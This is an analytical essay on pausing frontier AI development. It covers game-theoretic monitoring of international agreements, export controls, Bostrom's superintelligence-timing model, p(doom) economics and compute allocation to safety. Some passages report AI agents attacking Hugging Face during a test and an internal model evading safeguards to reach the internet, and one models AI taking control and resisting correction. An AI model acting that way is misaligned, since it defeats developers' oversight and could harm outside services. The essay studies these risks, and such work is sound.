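The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 units after 18.9 months, after which the agreement is no longer worthwhile. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts at least 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. When both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, compliance becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts 25.5 months. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. A limit on new data centres could therefore prolong a pause, but it would also hold back uses of AI unrelated to frontier development.

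Agreements between near equals are harder. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the countries would not agree at all if monitoring stayed at its original price.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats despite the deterrent has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to resume racing. In the simulations, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than race. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

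### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to these products was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Later that month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but the chips also give those developers more compute.

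Washington has also restricted access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. Such an order makes it harder for rival countries to learn from the models, but it also excludes researchers in allied countries.

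In Gan's simplified comparison, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, lengthens a 12-month catch-up time by 1.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens it by 2.9 months. Better security at American laboratories might therefore protect the lead more than tighter chip controls, although Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of either.

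Amodei wants both chip controls and a slowdown. By lengthening the United States' lead, the controls would give it more time to slow down before China catches up. According to Semafor, he argued in January 2026 that democracies had to outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Export controls give the leader more time to respond to cheating, but they can also make an agreement less attractive to China and give it more reason to cheat. In Gan's game, the two countries would have equal shares of control if they raced. If the leader would get 55% instead, the follower gains less from avoiding a race, and the agreement ends after 10.8 months instead of 18.9.

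### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration rejects a slowdown at home because of China, and it also opposes international regulation that it considers globalist. AP reports that Altman accepts there is pressure to compete but says no amount of it "should justify recklessness".

Beijing objects to the chip controls as an attempt to hold back its development, and it favours international bodies in which it would have a large say. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but supporting such a body doesn't commit China to slowing its own developers. Grace points out that if Washington would accept limits but fears that China would ignore them, Beijing is in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown.

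The two governments have agreed on limits before. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Amodei's September 2026 essay ranks possible further agreements by difficulty:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
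2. Tests for cyber and biological risks before a model's release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or a pause.

He thinks each side would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, since progress would still be fairly fast. He compares it with the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles but left both countries able to deter an attack. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors could count missile silos, while a developer can improve an AI system inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that a slowdown across countries is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world.

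The unspecified "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November could be any of these. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would be the easiest to accept, because neither government wants terrorists to have those weapons. Such a ban would make both countries safer without requiring either to slow its frontier developers or admit inspectors to its data centres.

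## How much risk the benefits would justify

Even if Washington and Beijing could enforce a slowdown together, they would still have to decide how much danger to accept to get AI's benefits sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people now alive could gain from superintelligence even at a high risk that it kills everyone, because without it they will all die anyway. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for humanity should normally refuse even a 1% risk. They differ mostly because Bostrom counts extra years of life for existing people, while Growiec and Prettner count extra consumption and include later generations.

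### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Suppose people can expect A more years of life without it and B more years if the launch goes well, and that the launch kills everyone at once with probability x. Launching then gives them (1 − x) × B expected years, which is more than A if

x < 1 − A/B

Bostrom sets A at 40 years, because people live to about 73 on average worldwide and the median person is a little over 30. For B, he supposes that new medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, and

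1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

Launching would therefore raise life expectancy unless the risk of death exceeded about 97%. If superintelligence did not affect ageing, it might add only 20 years of life. The break-even risk would then be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The rule assumes that every survivor benefits equally. If only one in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest got 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall from 97% to 77%. The rule also treats death as the worst outcome, although a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, could keep others alive in misery. Bostrom has told critics that the rule is meant only to show when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added more realistic models because the rule leaves so much out.

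### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom's timing model treats superintelligence like a risky heart operation. A patient may do better to wait until surgeons have improved, but the disease may kill him first. Each year in the model, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, but one person in 40 dies of other causes.

If the risk is now P and falls at a yearly rate r, another year of waiting removes about r × P of it. During that year a share m₀ of people die who would have had a 1 − P chance of a very long life. The safety gain may be larger at first, but it shrinks as P falls. The best moment to launch is when waiting stops paying, which is when

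P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (0.025) and m₁ the death rate after a successful one (0.0007). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes a little over nine years. The formula gives these waits in other cases:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
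|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

An early launch makes more sense when safety progress is very fast, because little risk remains after a year or two, or very slow, because people would die while waiting for safety that hardly improves. Slower progress shortens the wait even at a starting risk of 95%, from 31 years to 17 if the risk falls by 0.1% a year instead of 1%.

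These waits are probably too short. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure for the world's population is only about 0.75%. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people are young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.75%, the nine-year wait would become 20 years. The right answer is somewhere in between, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

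Discounting, which gives less weight to later years of life, also favours waiting. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk, if the choice is to launch now or never, therefore falls from 97% to 44%. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. However, if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because a delay postpones the improvement.

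Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once. Bostrom accounts for this reluctance with a formula from health economics in which each added year is worth somewhat less than the one before. Under that formula, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. This lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%.

### Fast development, then a pause

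Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then examine the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier pace, and very little after that. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth" because, under these assumptions, it is often worth reaching AGI sooner to start the productive period sooner, and the best pause before deployment usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

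The advice depends on the assumption that safety research becomes so productive at the end. In the model, all the danger also comes at launch, so nothing can go wrong during the pause. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a system can do serious harm while researchers are still examining it, hurrying towards that stage is more dangerous than it is in the model.

Tests would help people decide when to end the pause. In Bostrom's example, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its real risk. A few tests can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they would expose a system with a 95% risk. He therefore recommends a policy that ends the pause based on test results instead of on a fixed date. This policy would help only if developers were willing to wait when the results were bad.

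The best length of a pause also depends on what else is happening. Bostrom would shorten the pause if systems just short of AGI were making the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and lengthen it if medicine advanced without AGI. If people knew that a treatment would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten.

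A badly planned pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes that the public can't see. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could leap ahead when it ends, before anyone has adapted to the intermediate systems. Bostrom worries least about a pause in which a leading developer uses up some of its own lead, since it would end when a competitor caught up. But he thinks current leads are a few months at most. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk that it would become permanent.

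One reader of the paper argued that following the timing model would mean never launching. The model counts only people alive when it is run, and their average remaining life expectancy may be 40 years each time. By this argument, if the recommended wait is three years today, it will still be three years next year and every year after that.

This would be right if the risk never fell, but under the formula, the launch comes when the risk falls to a certain level, not after a certain time. In the example with a nine-year wait, the risk drops from 50% to 36% in three years, and rerunning the model then gives a wait of about six more years. Births complicate this slightly, because a younger population can reasonably wait longer, but they don't postpone the launch forever as long as the risk keeps falling.

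People could still postpone it forever for reasons outside the model. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but always wants another minute. If the people in charge are neither old nor ill, waiting may suit them, and later their successors. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single dominant developer or an international body has wide freedom to choose the date.

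### When more wealth is worth little

Advocates of faster AI development also expect it to raise incomes, but extra income justifies much less risk than extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, the Stanford economist cited earlier on weak links, models a planner who can use AI to speed up growth. Each year of use carries the same risk of extinction, and the planner must decide when to stop. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

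Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for that value:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so value rises without limit as consumption grows. When θ is greater than 1, value never exceeds 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become.

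Suppose θ is 1.5, which makes the ceiling 2, and people already consume 100 times the minimum. Their consumption is then worth 1.8 under the formula. Unlimited wealth could raise that only to 2, so they should accept at most a 10% immediate risk of death (1 − 1.8/2) to get it. But if AI let them live 1,400 years instead of 40 at their present standard of living, they would accept a risk of up to 97%, as in Bostrom's model. The acceptable risk is higher because a longer life multiplies the number of years by 35, while more wealth can add at most a ninth to the value of each year.

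In a simplified version of Jones's problem with the same numbers, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If θ is 1, the planner should run AI for 54 years, which brings the total chance of extinction to 42%. If θ is 1.5, the planner should not run it at all. Jones found that a planner tolerates much more risk if AI also lowers mortality, which fits the comparison between extra wealth and extra years of life.

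In Growiec and Prettner's main example, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3%. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to about 45% if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates of how people behave put θ above 1. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came after at least 196 years of fast growth.

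The 0.28% limit should not be taken literally, because it depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which leaves almost nothing to gain. If people instead consume 100 times the minimum, the same calculation gives a limit of about 6%, which is about 20 times the published figure but still far below Bostrom's 97%. Growiec and Prettner also warn that θ describes how individuals treat their consumption, and that nobody knows whether it describes how humanity should treat its own extinction.

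They also break the risk into steps. Let p₁ be the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human interests from the start, and p₄ the chance that its goals are good at first but it resists correction later. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step has a 50% chance, the total is about 19%. The second step also affects the benefits, because Growiec and Prettner think growth of 30% is possible only if AI takes over, since people would make decisions too slowly for such an economy. On this view, the largest gains in income come only with the largest danger. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people stay in charge and AI raises growth to perhaps 4%. If that is possible, refusing the gamble gives up less than the model suggests.

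A planner who can't stop AI might still pay to make it safe. Even with θ at 1, which favours taking risks, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That would make people eight times poorer, but an economy growing at 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years.

### People who do not exist yet

People alive today would normally die over the next century and be survived by their children and grandchildren, but if AI killed everyone tomorrow, no one would be left. Growiec and Prettner note that people may therefore sensibly take risks with their own lives that humanity should not take with its existence. Bostrom's calculation omits this difference because he deliberately considers only people now alive.

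Counting future lives greatly changes the answer. With 0.75% of people dying each year, and each losing 1,400 years of life, a one-year delay shortens the lives of people now alive by about ten years on average. Humanity would probably survive natural hazards such as asteroids for at least a few hundred thousand more years, according to estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite. Assuming it would survive for 300,000 years at the present population, and that future lives count as much as present ones, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 30,000. Bostrom himself made this kind of argument in 2003, finding that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

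Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks such arguments give far too much weight to speculation. He believes policy should usually benefit the billions of people who are alive or will soon be born, rather than treat them as negligible because of what might happen in millions of years. The calculation above is open to this criticism because nobody can know how many people will live 200,000 years from now, or whether a decision made today will still matter to them.

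People who share Barnett's view add that most voters don't care much about the distant future either. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, and demand for cheap fuel has repeatedly outweighed concern about the climate. Their critics answer that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on services for present citizens, and often leave later generations with large debts. Both sides have a point, because people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

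A modest concern for the future is enough to delay the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who cares only about people now alive would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of 6%.

The economists' caution also does not depend on the distant future. Growiec and Prettner's planner refuses most risks even with a 3% discount rate, which makes welfare a century from now count about a twentieth as much as welfare today. Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against the calculation with 300,000 years than against theirs.

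In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of people who die in a launch, instead of the chance that everyone does. A reader pointed out that the simple rule would then justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Yet if future people matter even slightly, Bostrom's gamble is worse, because it could leave no one to have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good objections to the killing, but they don't support taking the gamble.

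### The old and the young

Even among the living, the best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the timing formula, an immediate launch is best for someone with eight years left to live, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

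Many philosophers think society should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours launching superintelligence earlier, since the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait. But it favours a later launch if about seventy years make a full life and years beyond that add little, because the old would then have little to gain, while the young could lose most of a full life.

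Bostrom rejects the idea of a full life. He suspects that more years seem unappealing in old age because they usually bring pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor health, but it doesn't show that they would put their grandchildren at risk to live longer.

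He does consider that kind of concern. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. That seems doubtful, because a person of 80 who dies a few years early loses less than a child of five who dies in a failed launch, and most families would probably choose to prevent the child's death.

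### Who agreed to the gamble

A heart patient risks his own life, after a doctor has explained the risk to him. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

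Such a vote would be hard to organise, and supporters of speed can reply that nobody has asked the dying to consent to a delay. But a majority that regretted a delay could end it, though too late for those who had died in the meantime, whereas nobody could undo extinction. The actual decision will probably fall to a few politicians and company leaders, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks.

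Häggström also complains that the models measure people's welfare and mostly ignore what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the assumption that everyone wants to maximise their expected years. He worries most that policymakers will take the models literally. He doesn't think Bostrom can escape responsibility for that by calling the models an exploration of one moral view.

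In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is useful to study the parts separately. He also pointed out that real governments give people in other countries even less weight than his models give them. The paper ends by denying that it supports any particular policy. But a motto about moving swiftly is easier to remember than that denial, so Häggström's fear is reasonable.

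Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, but they write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they too would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds. They want to take the time to do it properly, and note that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure. In the meantime, they argue, the sick have better chances with ordinary medical research, AI systems built for narrow medical tasks, and preserving their brains until doctors can revive them.

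Their objection applies to the simple rule but not to the timing model, which lets people wait for years. The deeper disagreement is about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. If that is almost certain, launching early would almost certainly not save the people who would die during a delay. The other treatments matter at any level of risk, because each one that works means fewer people die while waiting. Medical research has the best record of the three, and brain preservation has the weakest, since nobody has ever revived a person from a preserved brain.

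Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or brain preservation would justify a longer wait. He thinks it at least somewhat likely that existing preservation methods work, but notes that hardly anyone uses them and that longevity research has so far been slow. He tested a scenario in which the death rate fell to its post-launch level before anyone launched superintelligence. The best pause became only moderately longer with a 3% discount rate, partly because he assumes that most of the safety gains come early. It became much longer with a 1.5% rate and a high risk that safety work could reduce only slowly. He did not estimate how likely such a medical advance is, although the case for hurrying depends heavily on having no other way to save the people now alive.

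## How much safety a delay buys

In Bostrom's timing model, the best time to launch superintelligence depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and he has to assume that rate. A delay lowers the risk only if people use it to learn about AI systems or to build protection against them.

Suppose a technology can't be withdrawn once it is in wide use. It has a 90% chance of being good, which would be worth 10 units a year, and a 10% chance of being bad, which would do 50 units of harm a year. Introducing it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units a year on average, or 40 units over ten years. If waiting a year would reveal which kind it is, people could introduce it only if it is good. They would then gain 0.9 × 10 × 9 = 81 units on average over the remaining nine years, about twice as much as by introducing it now. If the year reveals nothing, they face the same odds later and gain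 36 units on average, a tenth less than if they hadn't waited.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways to learn about a new technology. People can learn by waiting, which means keeping the technology at its present scale while, for instance, researchers study an existing model. They can also learn by doing, which means deploying it more widely or developing it further. For example, OpenAI discovered how hundreds of agents could cooperate in an attack only because it was running tens of thousands of them. Waiting postpones the technology's benefits, while learning by doing may spread something dangerous that nobody can take back.

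Economists who consider only one kind of learning reach opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt a technology, depending on which kind they consider. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, and finds that adoption should be gradual. In a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, society learns from adoption itself, which generally favours faster adoption.

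Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both kinds at once. In their model, a firm controls the technology and knows at least as much about it as the regulator. The firm may also suffer less than society if the technology is bad, or gain more if it is good. They show that no policy does better for the regulator in the worst case than an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date, which the regulator revises as it learns more.

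The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. A firm that always goes up to the limit follows that path exactly. If a firm stays below the limit even though it is keener on the technology than society is, it has probably learned something bad or wants to be able to stop later, and its caution benefits society too. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon, so a firm can't get a better rule by holding back or rushing ahead.

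The result depends on strong assumptions. The technology must be either good or bad, and everyone must start with the same estimate of the odds. More of a good technology must always benefit both the firm and society, and more of a bad one must always harm both. This excludes firms that profit from a technology that harms everyone else, which is a common reason for regulation. The regulator must also be able to see how far the firm has gone and enforce a hard limit.

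The theorem also doesn't establish how fast is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend it to cases in which a bad technology can become good while people wait, for example through safety research, and the speed limit is still the best policy. But to set the limit, a regulator would need to know how quickly bad technologies become good.

### The danger of a model and the danger of the next one

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tries to put numbers on this. The catastrophe in his model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. He again uses the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which ends with AI that surpasses top experts at nearly all mental work. The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

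hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger of running the present model for a month, because a model in use may act against its developers' intentions at any time. The second, k, is the danger of each unit of added capability, because nobody fully knows the properties of a stronger model before training it. S is the amount of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models and seeing what happens inside them. Adding 0.69 to S halves both dangers, for the present model and every later one.

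If developers halve their speed, they still take the same steps, so the total danger from those steps doesn't change. But people spend twice as long with each model, so a slowdown increases the risk if nobody learns anything from it. In one of Gan's cases, a rule cuts capability research from 50% of a developer's compute to 7.7%, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

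A month's pause reduces the total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of safety work removes, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the present model running for that month. At the start of the scenario, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe) and w is only 0.002. A month's pause then removes about 0.117 of hazard. From about month 16, the pause adds more danger than it removes, because the present model is already dangerous and there is little development left for new knowledge to protect.

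Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early because researchers learn more from stronger models. Gan tests a similar idea in his 18-month scenario. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for later models, the best 12-month pause starts around month 9, but it lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than an immediate pause. These results don't show that a pause in 2023 would have been well timed, because Gan's scenario starts with far stronger models than existed then.

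### Seventeen months of safety work

Gan then asks whether a government could promise that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. The second promise is meant to prevent a rival from overtaking. His ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month, which is hardly strict. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. Safety work has to reduce that by a factor of

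2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57

which is about 5.8 halvings. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30, the usual 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of nothing else would be too few, and no rule could keep both promises.

More compute helps less than one might expect. A developer that puts all its compute into safety, instead of the usual 5%, uses 20 times as much but learns only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because developers learn from models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of compute:

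0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.7

A lower limit of 17.2 months doesn't show that any real plan would work, because the developer also has to build the models. Gan's plan is to stop capability research at the start, put all compute into safety for up to a year, and then develop the models at the original pace while continuing some safety work. In the table, a productivity of 1 means that safety research works as well as Gan assumes:

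| Plan | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Risk of catastrophe at productivity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety work, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% of compute for safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |
| A year of safety work, then 5% of compute for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |

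At full speed the risk is 75%. The first plan cuts it to 8% even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, but customers lose 13% of the services they would have received over five years. They get nothing for 30 months, and the five-year loss is that small only because AI services would be so much more plentiful afterwards. Few companies could survive that long without customers, so a government would probably have to pay. The 13% also excludes losses to people who aren't customers, such as a patient who dies before a cure arrives.

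Developers can get some of the safety without a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving compute from customers to safety work while capability research continues as usual. If customers give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, and the developer does most of the extra safety work early, a starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and one of 25% falls to 14%. For the same loss of services, none of the tested rules that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by more than one additional percentage point.

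This is a good argument for trying safety work before a slowdown, though a 51% chance of catastrophe is still appalling. Getting it much lower means taking more compute from customers, and each further cut hurts them more. At some point it does less harm to take the compute from capability research and slow that down instead. One frontier company may already be at that point. In its 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than paying customers, which leaves relatively little to take from them.

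### One group's judgements

The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies and the year a rival would need to catch up. These figures are judgements, and Gan added his own assumptions about matters such as compute and learning.

The most important number is how much hazard a month of safety research removes, because it corresponds to s, the share of expected harm that a month of extra safety work prevents. Gan puts it at 8.3% for the usual amount of research, a figure he derived from a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The project thinks the risk would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce the fall. Because he built this reduction into the model, citing his results as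 evidence that a year's pause greatly reduces the risk would be circular. They are better evidence of how a pause's length, timing and downsides depend on one another.

Other forecasters expect much less danger. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10% for similar outcomes. When he reruns the scenario with lower risks, safety research needs to be just as productive as before, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. But the benefit shrinks, because if the risk at full speed is 5%, a year's delay can remove at most five percentage points, while customers lose as much as they would if it were 75%.

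Early safety knowledge might also not apply to later models. Developers now look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning that models write down, and that method would be of little use if later models stopped reasoning in words. If half of all safety knowledge became useless by the time the final model was built, the year-first plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

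Amodei is more hopeful, and argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He also writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection is fair, because nobody has measured how much risk the more productive research removes.

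### Chips that pile up during a pause

Bostrom worries that AI could advance suddenly when a pause ends, which is a common objection to pausing. Chipmakers would keep delivering chips and companies would keep building data centres during the pause, so developers could train much stronger models in quick succession once it ended.

Gan's model shows when this would happen. Compute in his scenario doubles every six months, so after a year a developer has four times as much. If it needed half its compute to keep to its original schedule, it now needs only

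(1/2) / 4 = 1/8

The other seven-eighths are free for safety research and customers, and each new model arrives exactly a year late.

But a simple pause doesn't require the developer to limit capability research to an eighth of its compute. If it goes back to using half, it has four times as much compute for that research as it would have had at the same stage without a pause. Gan assumes that this doubles the speed of research. By his equations, the developer would then finish about 11 months after the pause instead of 18, making up nearly seven of the 12 months it had lost. The objection is therefore strong against a pause with no rule for what follows, but much weaker if the pause also comes with limits on capability research afterwards.

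A jump in capability isn't always more dangerous in the model. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because people wait with a fairly safe model and then spend less time with the dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. But Gan assumes a step is equally dangerous whether developers take it quickly or slowly. Critics of a pause worry that this is false. Testing a model and repairing the software it can attack take time, so two steps in a month may well be more dangerous than two steps in a year.

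A limit on capability research would also be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety research is harder to tell from capability research, and legitimate safety research can make models more capable. If the limit were on the share of compute a developer uses for capability research, the developer could respond by buying more chips. But if companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't use them for training, less compute would pile up.

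### What the companies' pauses achieved

OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and used the time to isolate its test computers and extend its monitoring. In September an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz reports, and OpenAI paused again. The work done during the first pause evidently didn't solve the problem, though it may still have helped, since nobody knows how many other escapes the new controls prevented.

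The second pause covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The company says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. Stopping evaluation is safer when the evaluation itself may cause harm, but it also prevents people from learning through tests. OpenAI has also limited its experimental systems' access to the internet and created a "Control Room" for shutting models down in an emergency. Both measures directly address the last failure and should limit the damage from a model that misbehaves, but they don't make misbehavior less likely.

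The pauses kept OpenAI at the level of GPT-6 Astra only briefly. It dropped plans to release a successor in September after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But by 1 December AISI had published its results for the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay was not a response to an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of the work. Small-scale research and development continues. In recent months Anthropic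 has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is moving more than 100 others. It has begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models, to make their parameters harder to steal. It is also revising its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and replacing outside software with its own where it can.

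Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings give him some support. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now bring roughly as much progress as twelve did then. But Lifland estimated that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

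At Gan's rate of 8.3% a month, six extra weeks of safety research would remove about 11% of later hazard, while two and a half days would remove only 0.7%. Moving staff to safety work may matter more than the delay itself. In Gan's model, a developer that raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% learns roughly 20% faster for as long as it keeps the higher share. That result is for compute, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of adding staff. But more than 100 additional people could still be working on safety long after the six weeks are over.

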